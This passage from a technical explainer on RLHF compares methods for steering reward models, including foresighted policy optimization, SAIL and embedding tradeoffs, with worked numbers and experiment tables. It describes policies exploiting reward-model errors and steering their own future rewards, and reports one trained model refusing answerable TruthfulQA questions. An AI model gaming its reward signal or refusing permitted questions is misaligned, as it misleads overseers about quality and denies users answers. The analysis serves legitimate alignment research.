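Calculating the exact steering term would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every reward-model parameter. Gauthier and colleagues therefore simplify it in their method, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO). They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the answer itself, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of the fully fitted ones. The corrected score is

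$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\big\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and a true value of 1, while B has a reward of 2.5 and a true value of 2.4. Let the squared gradient norm be 1 for both answers and $\gamma$ be 0.5. A is overrated by 2 points, so its corrected score is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. B is overrated by only 0.1, so its corrected score is 2.45. The policy now prefers B, the better answer.

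Unlike the exact term, this relaxed version always penalizes an overrated answer, because a squared norm can't be negative. In the politeness example, the rude answer's steering term changes from a bonus of 5.76 to a penalty of 7.2, before multiplying by $\gamma$. The Hessian already equals 1 in that example, so the sign change comes from replacing $\bar g$. The relaxed correction is safer here because it approximates the exact term poorly.

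Besides adding foresight, the correction has a much simpler effect, which is to blend the learned reward with the true value. With $c = \gamma\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$, the corrected score is $(1-c)\,r(y) + c\,U(y)$. In the example with A and B, $c$ is 0.5, so the corrected scores are halfway between the learned reward and the true value. When $c$ is 1, the corrected score equals the true value.

Larger values of $c$ overshoot. With $c = 3$, an answer with a reward of 0 and a true value of 1.5 would score 4.5, while B, the better answer, would score 2.2.

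A developer who knew the true value of every answer wouldn't need a reward model. FPO's practical version estimates the error from how the reward model changed in its last update. One gradient step on an answer with learning rate $\eta$ changes its score by about

$$-\eta\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\big\|^2$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, training on answer A would lower its score from 3 to about 2.98. Dividing the change by the learning rate gives −2, the relaxed correction before multiplying by $\gamma$. This *lookahead* version uses the difference between two successive copies of the reward model, so it needs no true values when scoring answers. But it assumes that the reward model has just trained on the answer it is scoring. For a new answer, the change reflects what the model learned from other answers, which may not apply to the new one.

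For pairs, both versions replace the error $r(y) - U(y)$ with the reward model's overconfidence, which is its predicted probability that $y$ wins minus the true probability. The relaxed version gets the true probability from the judge that labels the pairs, while the lookahead version estimates the overconfidence from the change in the score gap.

### A larger reward model also prevents collapse

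Gauthier and colleagues first tested the relaxed correction on toy problems in which an answer is a list of numbers and the true value peaks at one point. In the main test, answers had ten numbers, and the reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Ordinary training first moved toward the peak, then drifted away as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. FPO, which could use the true value, ended close to the peak. The result held across five random seeds.

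Simpler changes also helped ordinary training. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping every past answer in the training data let the policy approach the peak, but keeping only the latest 500 didn't reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping the old data worked best.

In another toy problem, the reward model is linear, so it can't represent a peak. Gauthier and colleagues prove that in an idealized form of ordinary training, each update only rescales the reward model's weights, so the policy can only move along the line they initially define. The policy misses the best answer unless that answer is on the line, and even along the line it overshoots the best point. The proof shows that ordinary training can fail, but not that exact foresight would always do better.

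The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during the neural-network run, and it failed at all of them. The relaxed correction still pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as a version using the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions).

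This check offers limited reassurance because it concerns the Hessian, whereas the sign change in the politeness example came from replacing the average gradient. The toy policy also sampled answers that were very close together, so the average gradient was nearly the same as each answer's own gradient, but a language model's answers vary much more.

### The test on a language model

For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 500 steps with one prompt per step. At each step:

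1. The policy writes eight answers, and a frozen copy of the original Llama model writes a reference answer.
2. Ordinary training selects the answer with the highest reward. FPO selects the one with the highest corrected score.
3. The frozen Llama model labels the selected answer against the reference answer, and this label updates the reward model.
4. The policy trains to imitate the selected answer.

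They then asked the resulting models all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Qwen3.5-9B compared the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
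| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version has a clear lead, but it also used more information than ordinary training. It used the judge's preferences to select among the eight answers, while ordinary training used only the learned reward. Gauthier and colleagues don't report a run that simply selects the judge's preferred answer, so we can't tell whether the FPO formula adds any benefit beyond that extra information.

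The lookahead version is the fairer test, but its evidence is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties. Each method was also trained only once, so the p-value doesn't reflect how much the results would vary between training runs.

Lookahead's estimate was better than that result might suggest. It had the right sign for 92.7% of candidate answers, and the correction changed the selected answer in 224 of the 500 steps. But selection also depends on the estimated size of the error, which can be wrong even when the sign is right.

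The "true preferences" in this experiment are also unusual, because the frozen Llama model gives higher values to answers whose text is more predictable to it. Relaxed FPO therefore favours answers that the original model would be likely to write, and its lead may come partly from staying closer to that model, since the policy update had no explicit KL penalty to keep it close. A comparison with the original model would help test this, but Gauthier and colleagues don't report one.

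Some of the gain may also come from more cautious answers, since the TruthfulQA judge had instructions to penalize confident false statements. In several of the published examples, relaxed FPO responded that it couldn't provide the information, including on a question whose answer was simply the United Arab Emirates. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, so general knowledge didn't measurably decline.

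Finally, only the last layer of the reward model was trained. This makes its fitting problem convex, much as the theory requires, but it also stops the policy from changing the features the reward model uses. Training the whole network would give the policy more ways to steer the reward model.

### SAIL puts the reward model first

One can also reverse the order, with the reward model as leader and the policy as follower. In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) choose the reward that best fits labels on the answers of the policy that is optimal for that reward. Solving this directly would again require second derivatives and a matrix inverse. They avoid both with the identity behind DPO, which writes the reward in terms of its optimal policy. The two levels then collapse into one objective:

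$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_w,\,y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f_\theta\big], \qquad f_\theta = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the label. This is the DPO objective on the policy's own answers, but $\theta$ also affects which pairs appear. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

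The first term is the usual DPO update, and online DPO uses only this term. The second is a REINFORCE update with $f_\theta$ as the reward, which makes a pair more likely when the implicit reward predicts its label well. Ding and colleagues say this encourages diverse answers and efficient exploration.

Diverse answers are often easier to rank, even when they aren't better. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model writes them equally often, and β is 1. The best policy writes the better answer 73% of the time. If the two answers in each pair are independent samples, SAIL's objective is highest at about 69%, because writing the worse answer more often produces fewer pairs of identical answers, whose labels can't be predicted. The bias is small here, but it shows that the leader can gain by changing the data instead of improving the reward.

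SAIL can also replace some of the labels with the policy's own predictions, which adds a third term to the gradient. In Ding and colleagues' simplified formula, the combined weight on the usual DPO gradient is $1 + \lambda f_\theta$, where $\lambda$ is the share of self-generated labels. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a pair has a weight of 0.97 if the policy considered its label 90% likely, but only 0.10 if it considered the label 5% likely. The policy therefore learns least from the labels it considers least likely. This reduces the effect of wrong labels, but also of correct labels that would fix the policy's mistakes.

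Ding and colleagues compared three versions with ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 judged the win rates against the chosen answers in the dataset.

| Training | New answers during training | Source of the new labels | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | No | – | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | No | The policy | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | Yes | The policy | 50.4% | 8.33 |
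| SAIL-DPR | Yes | A fixed reward model | 47.2% | 8.61 |

Both versions that generated new answers clearly beat DPO. The DPO baseline was offline, so the new answers alone could explain much of the gain. The comparison doesn't include a run of online DPO without the extra gradient terms, which would separate the effect of the new answers from that of the extra terms.

Generating new answers also added time. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SAIL-DPP took 86% longer than DPO, and SAIL-DPR 189% longer. SAIL-DPP could become unstable when more than 30% of its data came from the policy, or when the coefficient on the added gradient was above 0.4.

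Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analyse when SAIL's training reliably reaches its optimum. They can guarantee a well-behaved objective only while β times the distance moved from the starting policy in parameter space stays below about 0.174. To fix this, they add a penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which reverses the usual order of the two policies. The penalty grows quickly when the policy stops writing answers that the reference model writes. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, training converges to the best policy within a bounded region.

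The proof assumes that only the policy's last layer is trained, on fixed features. It also addresses only whether training reaches the maximum of the modified objective, not whether that maximum is the policy people would prefer. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses label errors, a separate weakness, by optimizing SAIL's objective for the worst errors within a set limit.

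### Who should lead?

The order matters because the leader can account for how the follower will respond. A policy that leads can give answers that raise its future scores, while a reward model that leads can assign scores that change the policy's answers. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the earlier method STA-RLHF also made the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. Gauthier and colleagues added an explicit derivation of the steering term.

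In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the provider of the reward model moves first. The provider knows the user's preferences and picks whatever reward will lead the language model to serve the user best, even if it differs from the user's own reward. In the earlier example of two answers worth 1 and 0, with β at 1, a truthful reward gives a policy that writes the better answer 73% of the time, and exaggerating the gap to 3 raises this to 95%. A cap on the reward limits how far the provider can push the policy, which reduces the risk of exploitation when the provider's knowledge of the user is imperfect.

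The game can also be between two policies instead of a policy and a reward model. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), one policy writes an answer, and a second policy reads it and writes another. The payoff is how much five preference models disagree about the two answers. Those models are frozen during the game, so neither policy can steer them.

Treating the policy as the leader matches the order of events in the usual loop, because the policy writes the answers and the reward model then learns from them. But the theory also requires the reward model to finish learning before the policy changes again, so it fits methods that update both after every batch less well. OCRM's importance weights adjust the reward model to changes that have already happened in the policy, while FPO tries to account for how the policy will change the reward model next.

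### When the features change too

Training can also change a reward model's *embedding*, the list of features from which it computes an answer's score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how this affects the fit when people disagree.

A group's preferences can be circular even if each person's are consistent. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each two-thirds of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each win rate requires a score gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The three gaps would have to add up to zero around the circle, but they add up to about 2.08, so no set of scores can fit all three win rates.

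Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, the amount above the best possible loss, into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same. *Agreement cost* comes from preferences that the embedding can distinguish but no single set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound with one term for each part. As the embedding becomes more detailed, the first term falls, while a bound on the second rises.

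In the circular example, an embedding that doesn't distinguish answers 1 and 3 has an embedding loss of 0.057 per comparison between different answers and no agreement cost. An embedding that separates all three answers has no embedding loss but an agreement cost of 0.057, so the total loss is the same.

With unlimited data and exact fitting, a more detailed embedding can't worsen the best achievable fit, because the score doesn't have to depend on the extra detail. But in Dong and colleagues' experiments with synthetic preferences and with ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase in loss beyond that level must therefore come from how they fitted or restricted the rewards.

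They also study what happens when the embedding, reward and policy all change together. In each round, the embedding and the reward are fit to preferences on the policy's current answers. The policy then multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here, a larger β means a larger step, the reverse of its role in the KL penalty. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of circular preferences is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next.

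The process can stop only when the update leaves every probability unchanged, which requires every answer the policy still writes to have the same reward. Dong and colleagues call these fixed points degenerate because the reward no longer ranks those answers. Such an end point isn't necessarily bad, because a policy that writes only the best answer also meets this condition. For example, if one answer always scores a point higher than another and β is 1, the better answer's share rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds, and approaches 100%.

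The result also depends on having no fixed reference model. If every round instead applies a KL penalty of weight 1 relative to the original model, the policy goes to 73% and stays there, while the reward model can keep learning the one-point gap from accurate labels. Methods that move the reference to the latest policy between rounds, as OCRM does, are closer to the process Dong and colleagues analyse, because each round multiplies the probabilities again.
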